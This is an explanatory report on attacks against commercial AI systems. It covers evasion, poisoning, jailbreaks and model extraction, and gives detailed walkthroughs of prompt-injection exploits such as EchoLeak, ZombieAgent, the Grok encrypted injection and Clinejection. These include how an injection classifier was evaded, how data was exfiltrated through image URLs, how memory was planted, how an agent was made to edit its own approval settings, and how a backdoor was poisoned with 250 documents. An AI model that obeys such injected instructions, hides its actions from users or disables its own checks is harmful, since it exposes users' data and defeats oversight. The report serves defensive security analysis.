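# Attacks on commercial AI systems and what governments spend to protect them

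## What counts as an attack on a commercial AI system?

A commercial AI system is a product or service that a company builds on a machine-learning model and offers to customers. Examples include spam filters, face-recognition checks, chatbots, and agents, which take actions such as sending email or running code as well as answering questions. An attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave, stop it working for other people, extract secrets from it, or get around limits its owner has set. A chatbot's wrong answer to an honest question is a failure but not an attack. Spammers have tried to get around filtering algorithms for decades, as Musser, Lohn and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023). In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that attacks on commercial AI were already happening.

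Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains an official taxonomy of them, currently set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy separates predictive systems, which sort or score things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. Within each group, it classifies attacks by when they happen (during training or after release), what the attacker can control, how much the attacker knows about the model, and the attacker's goal. That goal can be an availability breakdown, an integrity violation (the system does what the attacker wants instead of its job), a privacy compromise (which here includes theft of the model's own secrets) or, for generative systems only, misuse.

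The taxonomy excludes ordinary break-ins to the computers that run a model, classifying them as traditional cybersecurity. That is too narrow for a commercial product, because a customer whose chat history leaks has the same problem whether the attacker exploited the model or broke into the server. Musser and colleagues use "AI model" for the learned parameters alone and "AI system" for the parameters and everything around them, including sensors and hardware. Their definition of "AI system" fits commercial products better.

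### The parts of a system and what they are worth to an attacker

Take an assistant that reads and answers a firm's email. It has at least six parts worth attacking.

| Part | What it does in the product | What an attacker can want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the examples from which the model learns | Personal details that the model has memorised; a place to plant examples that change its behaviour |
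| Weights | Make up the model itself, as a very long list of learned numbers | A copy of an expensive product; full knowledge with which to design other attacks |
| Serving software | Loads the weights and carries requests and answers | Control of the machine; a slow or dead service |
| Instructions | Tell the model its job, in a "system prompt" that the developer puts ahead of the user's text | The text, which may be a trade secret; a way to override it |
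| Connected tools and data | Give the model mailboxes, files, web pages or a command line | Private documents; actions in the user's name |
| User accounts | Hold logins, past conversations and paid usage | The conversations; use of the model at someone else's expense |

Attackers can often use one part of a system to reach another. Someone who has the model's weights can use them to work out which inputs will make the model fail, which is called a white-box attack. Someone with only a customer's access has to mount a black-box attack, sending queries and studying the answers. Black-box attacks are harder, but any ordinary subscriber can attempt one.

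### The main classes of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it. A common example is a spammer rewording a message until the filter lets it through. In the version researchers usually study, the attacker starts with an input *x*, such as a photograph, picks a wrong label *t*, and looks for the smallest change *δ* for which the model assigns *x* + *δ* to *t*. An attacker who has the model's weights can search for *δ* using gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. An attacker without the weights can query the model instead, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Among 4,600 web-page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that someone had disguised by cropping, masking or blurring.

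In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data, or in documents the model later consults, to change its behaviour. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift what its spam filter had learned to accept. Attackers can also target models that learn from the open web by buying a domain that a training dataset links to and replacing the pages there. Some poisoning installs a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

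Model extraction is copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A rival might put many questions to a paid chatbot and train a cheaper model on the answers, a process called distillation. This produces an imitation rather than the original weights, although researchers have recovered one layer of a commercial language model's parameters through its public interface. Related attacks target the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can extract email addresses from some models at rates above 8 percent.

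A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model break its provider's rules. The user might present a forbidden request as part of a role-play, or write it in an encoding such as Base64. Encoding works because a model's safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than its general training, so the model can decode the request but has not learned to refuse it in that form.

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text on a white page telling the employer's AI screener to rank them first. This is indirect prompt injection, because the line arrives in a document and not from the person using the screener. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, an indirect injection usually harms the user. However, McHugh (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*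 that OWASP, a software-security foundation, lists jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so two counts of "prompt injection" may cover different kinds of attack.

A supply-chain attack compromises a product through a component, package or supplier it depends on. For example, a developer might download a free model from a public site in a file that runs hostile code when it loads. Even if the file contains no hostile code, the model's weights might contain a backdoor, which can survive further training by the developer.

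### Why a learned model is not like ordinary software

A flaw in an ordinary program is usually in particular lines of code, which the developer can fix with a patch. A model has no such lines to fix, because its behaviour comes from the training data and the training algorithm together. Musser and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict some weaknesses before training is finished, or test every input afterwards. They add that repair may require retraining, which is expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work, and may not succeed. They also note that when a company updates a model constantly, weaknesses can appear or disappear from one week to the next.

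It can be unclear whether a model has a flaw, because its behaviour is statistical and it will always misclassify some inputs. Wearing sunglasses makes face recognition harder, and Musser and colleagues ask when such ordinary behaviour becomes an attack. Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

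Language models pose an added difficulty because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. SQL injection is an older parallel. A website that pasted a visitor's text into a database command could end up running a command the visitor had typed. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the email to be summarised as a single run of text, and predicts what comes next. McHugh relays a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the SQL comparison is dangerous if it leads defenders to expect the same kind of fix. The centre calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

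Companies therefore tend to reduce risks they would once have removed. Musser and colleagues expect more companies to keep systems online with weaknesses they know about.

### Four grades of evidence

Reported attacks on AI range from classroom tricks to fraud, and it helps to sort them into four grades. Vassilev and colleagues' survey has an example of each grade, involving either face recognition or security filters.

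The lowest grade is the laboratory demonstration. Researchers printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or identify them as someone else, and another group put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a sign classifier. These experiments show that an attack can work under conditions the researchers chose, often including full knowledge of the model, but not whether it would work against any product on sale.

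A vulnerability confirmed in a product is stronger evidence. Researchers found a way to make malicious files pass Cylance's AI malware detector. Others trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. Customers were relying on both products, but neither finding led to attacks in the wild, according to Vassilev and colleagues. When a company patches a flaw of this kind, the patch is good evidence that the product was vulnerable, but no evidence that a criminal exploited the flaw.

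The next category is attacks attempted against systems in public use. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, whose face check applicants had to pass to get unemployment benefits in several US states, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of others. Numbers like these show that people have a motive to attack these systems, but the company could count only the attempts it caught, so the total leaves out those that succeeded.

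The top grade is an attack with documented harm. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me's face check as part of a US$2.5 million unemployment fraud. The case involves money and a victim, but the sum covers the whole scheme, not just the face check, and wearing a wig is very different from computing a perturbation.

Each grade of evidence bears on a different question, so no amount of evidence at one grade can replace evidence at another. Laboratory papers, however many there are, can't establish how often theft happens, and a single theft doesn't show how many other products are vulnerable. A shortage of documented harm is only weak evidence of safety, because victims may not notice an attack on a model and have little reason to publicize one.

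### How flaws get reported and numbered

Much of the second grade of evidence comes from coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, which confirms it and works on a fix. Both sides keep the flaw secret during this time, then publish it. OpenAI (2025), for instance, aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks researchers to withhold the details until it has a fix or an adequate workaround.

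The flaw usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number when it is published, so that everyone can refer to the same thing. The nonprofit MITRE runs the CVE Program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is its sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Several hundred organisations may assign numbers, many of them for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a product's maker normally has the first chance to decide whether to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision moves to the next level of the program's hierarchy. The rules also forbid anyone to grant or refuse a number solely because a product uses AI.

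Many AI flaws fit badly into the rules for assigning CVE numbers, which identify software vulnerabilities. To get a number, a weakness must damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or break a security policy. Flaws count as separate if each can be fixed independently. That test is hard to apply to a jailbreak that works on models from five companies, because the models have no shared code behind the flaw and there may be no complete fix. The rules also advise against treating the bypass of a detector as a vulnerability unless the product claims to catch that specific pattern, which excludes most evasion of spam and malware filters. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and generally assigns no number to a flaw on its own servers, where a chatbot mostly runs. But a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot does have a number, CVE-2025-32711.

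Some in the industry think AI models should not get CVE numbers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that extraction, evasion and jailbreaks exploit a model doing what it was trained to do, so a number for each model would only repeat that models are open to known attacks. It says the number should go to the application that exposed the model without controls, with a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights. NVIDIA publishes models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument has some independent support. A working group that drafted a playbook for the CVE Board, which covers prompt injection, also found that most problems arise in applications. The argument does not settle where a customer should look up a weakness in the model itself. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer alternative, showed 40 entries for 2022 and 2023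 together, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Many flaws never reach that stage. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 17 percent specified which AI reports they would accept. CVE totals for AI therefore overrepresent bugs in the surrounding software and miss much of what goes wrong in models. A CVE number also doesn't mean that attackers have used the flaw. In *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, the security company Expel was tracking over 1,250 AI-related CVEs and, by its own measure, put the actual risk of exploitation at 4.2 percent.

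### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

AI security here means protecting AI systems, which is easy to confuse with using AI to break into other systems. NIST's draft guidelines of December 2025 separate the two, treating securing AI systems, defending networks with AI, and resisting AI-enabled attacks as three overlapping jobs. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, a Cybersecurity Dive report, describes an AI-enabled attack in which the AI product was the hackers' tool rather than their target. The hackers set one Claude Code agent to supervise another and breached at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, stealing medical records from at least one.

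A single incident can involve both an attack on an AI system and an attack that uses one. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with malware attacks the chatbot, then uses the malware to attack someone else. Vulnerability statistics can also mix the two. Under a trial scheme, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies may assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other people's software. Participants in a CVE Program (2026) forum in July said that AI-enabled discovery was already increasing the number of reports. A rising CVE count may therefore reflect AI's improved ability to find flaws in ordinary software rather than any change in attacks on AI.

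## How does hidden text take over AI assistants and agents?

An assistant that answers questions about someone's email has to read the email, and anyone who knows the address can add to what it reads. Indirect prompt injection exploits this. Without logging in to the product, the attacker leaves text where the assistant will come across it and waits for the user to ask an ordinary question.

### From a stranger's text to the user's data

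The attack has four steps. First, the attacker's text has to get into the model's context, which is everything the model receives before it answers. Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the user's files and messages for passages related to the question and pastes them into the prompt. McHugh uses the term "carrier" for the document that contains the attacker's text. The carrier, such as a bug report or calendar invitation, must look normal to anyone who opens it. It must also be relevant enough for the search to retrieve it, because the injection has no effect otherwise.

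Second, the model follows the text as an instruction. Attackers often hide the text from human readers, but the wording can be ordinary. McHugh distinguishes injections that try to overcome a model's training to refuse, as a jailbreak does, from injections that use permissions the assistant already has. For example, an email assistant is supposed to search a mailbox for a project file when asked, so the request is a problem only because it comes from an attacker.

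Third, other software acts on the model's output. A language model only produces text, but the product around it checks that text for requests to search a mailbox, open a web page or run a command, and carries them out with the user's permissions.

Fourth, the attacker gets the data out, often through a web address. When a browser or an assistant requests a page, the server can record the full address, including anything added to the end. If the injected text gets the model to add a password to an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read the password in the server's log. An image address works as well as a link and needs no click, because browsers fetch images automatically. McHugh also lists other channels, including email and public comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

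### Three conditions for data theft

An assistant is vulnerable to this kind of theft when it can access private data, reads content that strangers can write, and can send information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

An attacker can use hidden text to steal data only if the assistant reads strangers' text, holds private data and can send information out. If it reads only what its owner wrote, a stranger cannot give it instructions. If it reads the whole web but holds nothing private, an injection can distort a summary, but there is no private data to steal. If it has private data and reads strangers' text but cannot send anything out, the user may get an odd answer, but the attacker never sees it.

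The three features that make these attacks possible are also why people want these products. A firm buys an email assistant because it can read private mail, much of which comes from outside the firm, and act on it. Designers can also easily overlook some of the ways data can get out. For example, a designer who stops an assistant from sending email may forget that its chat window loads pictures, which can also leak data.

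Willison's rule is about data theft, and other attacks have fewer requirements. An injection can delete files or plant a false entry in an assistant's memory without sending anything back to the attacker, so the assistant only has to read untrusted text and have a tool that can do damage.

### EchoLeak, from email to leak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025). Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Only employees could open Copilot, but an attacker could exploit the flaw just by sending one of them an email.

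The original disclosure, also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Ravia, 2025), describes how the email got past a classifier that Microsoft had placed in front of the model to catch injections. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the person receiving the email, and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ravia attributes the classifier's failure partly to a shortage of real injections to train such classifiers on.

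The email also had to turn up in Copilot's searches. Such search systems often represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space and retrieve the passages nearest to the question. A short email occupies one point, so few questions would retrieve it. So the researchers wrote a very long email, which the software would split into chunks, and repeated their instructions under headings on common office topics. Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's search works, so the researchers were partly guessing, but Copilot did retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

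The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing links in Markdown, the plain-text formatting that chatbots use. The victim would still have had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which the browser would try to fetch as soon as the answer appeared.

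Microsoft's content security policy, a list of sites from which the page could load material, blocked the browser from fetching the image because the attacker's server was not on the list. Some Microsoft services were, so the researchers tried those. A route through SharePoint worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. A Teams service that fetches outside web addresses had no such requirement. The browser requested the image through Teams, which sent a request containing the stolen data to the attacker's server.

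Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to click a link or approve anything, though they did have to ask Copilot something. The email also contained an instruction to its recipient not to refer to it, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than an apparently broken link or image.

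The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name and organisation. The retrieved files could include confidential documents, but they were only some of the files the employee could open.

Most of the failures were familiar web-security problems, such as a filter that missed an alternative spelling and a trusted service that fetched pages for anyone who asked. The new problem was that a stranger's email could direct a model to a company's internal data, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation".

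Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on June 11. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included removing the uncommon link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, and adding an option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

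Microsoft said that attackers had not exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Customers would have struggled to check this themselves because a victim would have seen very little. EchoLeak is therefore a vulnerability confirmed in a product, the second of the four grades of evidence. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but only the researchers are known to have done so.

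Ravia also presents EchoLeak as a first, while Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These descriptions are compatible because Ravia acknowledges that earlier attacks had extracted data, but says they either required the user to point the chatbot at a hostile document or tightly limited what could leak.

A year later, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another leak in the same product. A single click on a crafted link could make Copilot's enterprise search expose emails, login codes and private files. The link contained the injected text, and two older kinds of web vulnerability helped get the data out. Microsoft patched the flaw and rated it 6.5 because the victim had to click. The National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, judging that no user interaction was needed, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click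 Exfiltrate Emails*.

### Similar flaws in other products

Between January and August 2026, researchers disclosed related weaknesses in products from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft. In one case, an attacker tampered with a real release of the coding agent Cline.

| Product | Entry point | What the user had to do | Consequence | Vendor response | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, June 2025) | Email from outside | Ask Copilot a work question | Theft of data in Copilot's context | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 | Vulnerability confirmed in a product |
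| ChatGPT with connected apps (ZombieAgent, January 2026) | Email or shared file | Ask about the inbox, or give ChatGPT the file | Theft of emails and chats; lasting instructions in memory | OpenAI fixed it on December 16, 2025 | Vulnerability confirmed in a product |
| Gemini with Google Calendar (January 2026) | Calendar invitation | Ask about the day's meetings | Leak of private meeting details | Google confirmed and fixed it | Vulnerability confirmed in a product |
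| Cline coding agent (February 2026) | Title of a GitHub issue | Install or update Cline | Unrequested software on developers' machines | Cline removed the vulnerable workflow; the tampered version was live for about eight hours | Attack with documented harm; injection is the probable route |
| Copilot Personal (CoSnitch, August 2026) | Link, or hidden text on a web page | Click the link, or ask for a summary of the page | Theft from connected accounts; lasting instructions in memory | Microsoft patched it on August 18, 2026 | Vulnerability confirmed in a product |
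| Grok (August 2026) | Web page | Ask for a summary of the page | Theft of the user's prompts and personal details | xAI acknowledged the report; the attack still worked on August 19 | Vulnerability shown in a live product, without the vendor's confirmation |

The security company Miggo put instructions for Gemini in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised that day's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless reply. In many company calendars the attacker could then read the new event, according to The Hacker News. The attack therefore did not need to send data out through a web address. Each instruction was something a real user might plausibly ask for, Miggo said in a report quoted by SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. A filter that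 looks for suspicious wording would therefore have had little to find. An earlier paper, quoted in Schneier's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), had demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini assistants through emails, invitations and shared documents.

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool leak data from a connected Gmail inbox. OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). The request for the attacker's page came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that a company monitoring its own machines could therefore have missed the theft.

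After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had been given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening them in order, without altering any of them. Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later. According to a summary of Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly.

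The attack on Grok used encryption to get past the filters that screen incoming text. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page that carried encrypted instructions and everything needed to decrypt them. Such filters do not run code, so they had only scrambled characters to check. When asked to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions in its own code-running tool. The model therefore received them as program output, which Adversa argues models scrutinise less than text from a web page. Grok then opened an address containing the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all the prompts in the conversation.

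Adversa reported the flaw on June 3, 2026, and tried to reach xAI twice more in August. After 11 weeks without a fix, it published its findings but left out the working attack text. Adversa, Aim, Radware and Varonis all sell some form of protection for AI agents, so they have a commercial reason to make such findings sound serious. Vendors' fixes confirm the flaws in the other products. The Grok finding has no such confirmation, although Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that the assistant was still leaking data when the article appeared. xAI had also dismissed an earlier report of leaked Grok chats as having no practical impact, according to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, even though three volunteers had reproduced the leak on the first attempt.

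The Copilot finding published that same week concerned a different product from the one EchoLeak targeted. Ars Technica and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) both referred to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business assistant, but the researchers' own account, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), names Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Clicking a crafted link opened Copilot in the victim's account and immediately ran a prompt contained in the link. That prompt could search a connected Gmail account and send the results to an outside server. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

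Varonis found the flaw by questioning Copilot about itself. Copilot answered that prompts could not run automatically, and its explanation named an undocumented setting that was supposed to be disabled. The researchers added that setting to a link, and the prompt ran automatically. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and the patch took about eight months, roughly twice as long as the one for EchoLeak. Varonis has seen no sign that attackers used the flaw.

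### What changed when chatbots gained memory and tools

An injection into an early chatbot could mislead the user or leak part of one conversation, but attacks now go further. McHugh cites the Promptware Kill Chain, a model that divides an attack into seven stages, from entering the system to achieving the attacker's aim. Attacks in 2023 covered two or three stages. By early 2026, a substantial share of the 36 studies and incidents reviewed for the model covered at least four.

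Memory lets an injection outlast the conversation in which it arrived. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and consult them in later chats. To reduce this risk, OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat after it had used a connected app. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connected app second. If a user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT, the file could plant a rule in memory telling ChatGPT to read a particular email from the attacker, and follow it, before answering each message. The user had to share the file only once, and the attack continued in new chats.

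The consumer version of Copilot had a similar weakness. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot save an instruction to its memory while still giving the user a normal-looking summary. Varonis found that the instruction stayed until the user deleted it in the memory settings. Changing the password, a usual response to a break-in, did not remove it, and neither did re-enrolling the device.

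A planted memory can do harm even if it doesn't send any data out. Varonis used one to make Copilot tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk, and Radware altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading health advice. Both were researchers' demonstrations, and neither company reported that a user had acted on such an answer.

Connected accounts also give an attack a way to spread. Radware had ChatGPT collect addresses from a victim's inbox and pass them to a server, which then sent the same hostile email to each one. Radware (2026) warned that this could lead to a "worm-like" campaign inside organisations. The comparison is partly fair, but the attacker's server sent the emails, and the attack could continue only through recipients who also used ChatGPT with a connected inbox.

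Coding assistants have changed the most. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes three generations: tools that completed lines of code from 2020, chatbots that discussed code from 2022, and, since 2024, agents that can read files, browse the web and run commands. A bad suggestion from a code-completion tool did nothing until a programmer accepted it, but an agent can act on hostile text before anyone has looked at it.

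An agent that can edit files may be able to switch off the safeguard that makes it ask the user to approve each command. A flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, could let hostile text in a bug report or code comment get the assistant to change its own settings file so that it ran later commands without asking. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025 by requiring users to turn on automatic approval themselves.

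On December 21, 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the project's incoming GitHub issues, which are public bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. Cline acknowledged in its post-mortem that instructions in an issue's title could have led Claude to run an attacker's code.

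That machine had limited permissions and could not publish software, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. Khan (2026), who found the flaw, showed in *Clinejection* that an attacker could plant files in the cache, wait for the release process to use them, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions. Someone who could only write the title of a bug report could therefore have sent malware to millions of developers.

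Khan published on February 9, 2026, after getting no response from Cline, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). The workflow had been open to attack until that day, and Cline has since removed it. On February 17, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, evidently using a publishing credential that still worked. The tampered version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), but the number of machines compromised may differ from the figure in the title.

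*Agent Compromised by Agent* traces the attack to a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue, while SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief obtained the credential. Prompt injection is the likely explanation, but part of the chain of events is inferred. The harm could have been worse. Cline says that no malicious code reached users and that nobody accessed their data, but people who trusted an official release still got a powerful program they had not chosen. This is the only one of the six cases with documented harm.

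Other coding agents have had the same weakness. The security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed that an attacker could hijack tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub by posting text on GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. One of the tools was Claude Code Security Review, which developers use to check code for security flaws.

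## How else have commercial AI systems been deceived, corrupted, copied or broken into?

Prompt injection works on products that read strangers' text and act on it. Many commercial AI systems do neither. A face check takes a picture and returns yes or no, and a malware detector takes a file and returns a score. Attackers have succeeded against these systems, and against chatbots, by disguising a model's inputs, tampering with the data it learns from, copying its answers in bulk, or breaking into the software and accounts around it.

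### Disguised inputs

Security products were early commercial targets for evasion because people who send malware or spam have a reason to study the filters that block it. In 2019, researchers added text from a harmless video game to the end of malicious files. The files still ran, but Cylance's detector scored many of them as safe. In another attack that year, researchers built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter, training it on the scores that the filter wrote into email headers.

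Both cases are in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the nonprofit behind the CVE Program. An early list, *Case Studies Page*, had 11 entries and reported that attacks had moved from academic settings into the real world. Most of the 11, though, came from researchers or from red teams, which attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. MITRE's red team, for instance, fooled a commercial face-identification service. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* breaks that exercise into ten steps, some of them ordinary hacking, such as finding a valid account.

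Starting in 2018, two people in China committed tax fraud by getting into the local government's tax system in Shanghai, according to AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023). The system checked users' identity with live face recognition. The two used a virtual camera, an app that other software treats as a real camera, to feed the check a video they had generated. According to PromptRiskDB, the face-recognition service accepted the video, and the fraudsters entered the tax system as their victim and sent invoices to supposed clients in the name of a shell company.

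MITRE (2023) puts the losses at over $77 million, while AVID lists $77 million as the amount the pair collected. These claims differ slightly, because the face value of a false invoice can be much larger than what anyone gains or loses by it. Despite this doubt, the attack did documented harm, and the sum is about thirty times the $2.5 million in the New Jersey unemployment fraud that got past ID.me's face check.

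It is less clear that the model failed. AVID files the case under "adversarial example", which among researchers usually means an input computed to make a model err. But the recognition model did its job by matching the face in the video to the right person. The mistake was to assume that the video came from a live camera, and a more accurate recognition model would not have prevented it. MITRE has since accepted a similar scenario from iProov, a company that sells identity checks, though this was a demonstration with no victim. iProov's red team used software to replace a phone's live camera feed, according to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*.

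### Tampering with what a model learns

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to pick up habits from the people who talked to it. Some of them organised to feed it abuse, and within a day Tay was posting racist messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologised. Learning was only part of the problem, because some of the worst posts were sentences that users had asked Tay to repeat. The case still belongs in the top grade of evidence because members of the public received the abuse and Microsoft lost the product, although nobody has put a monetary figure on the harm.

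Unlike Tay, which learned from strangers while it was running, current language models do most of their learning before release, from huge collections of text that developers gather from the public web. An attacker who wants to poison a model this way has to get material into the collection in advance. It was unclear how much material this would take for a large model. Earlier experiments had given the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, 0.1 percent in one case, which for a large model would mean writing an impractical amount of text.

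Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text. The work was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one). The largest models therefore read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

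Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger word and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until someone used the trigger, then produce gibberish. The team gave each model 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability assigned to the *i*-th token given those before it. It is higher for random words than for predictable prose. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

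The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 percent. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent would have had to plant 260 million tokens, some 600 times as many. Souly and colleagues had expected that the poison might not be diluted in larger models, because these train on more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn.

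In two further experiments, success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In the first, the team taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger. In the second, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that a trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 made little difference. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

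The finding about 250 documents concerns only the gibberish backdoor, which could spoil a model's output for anyone whose text contained the trigger. It did not leak data, insert flaws into code or get around safety rules, and Anthropic notes that earlier work had found such behaviours harder to plant. The team did not check whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues write that they had not demonstrated a complete attack, and they did not test any model near the size of today's leading ones.

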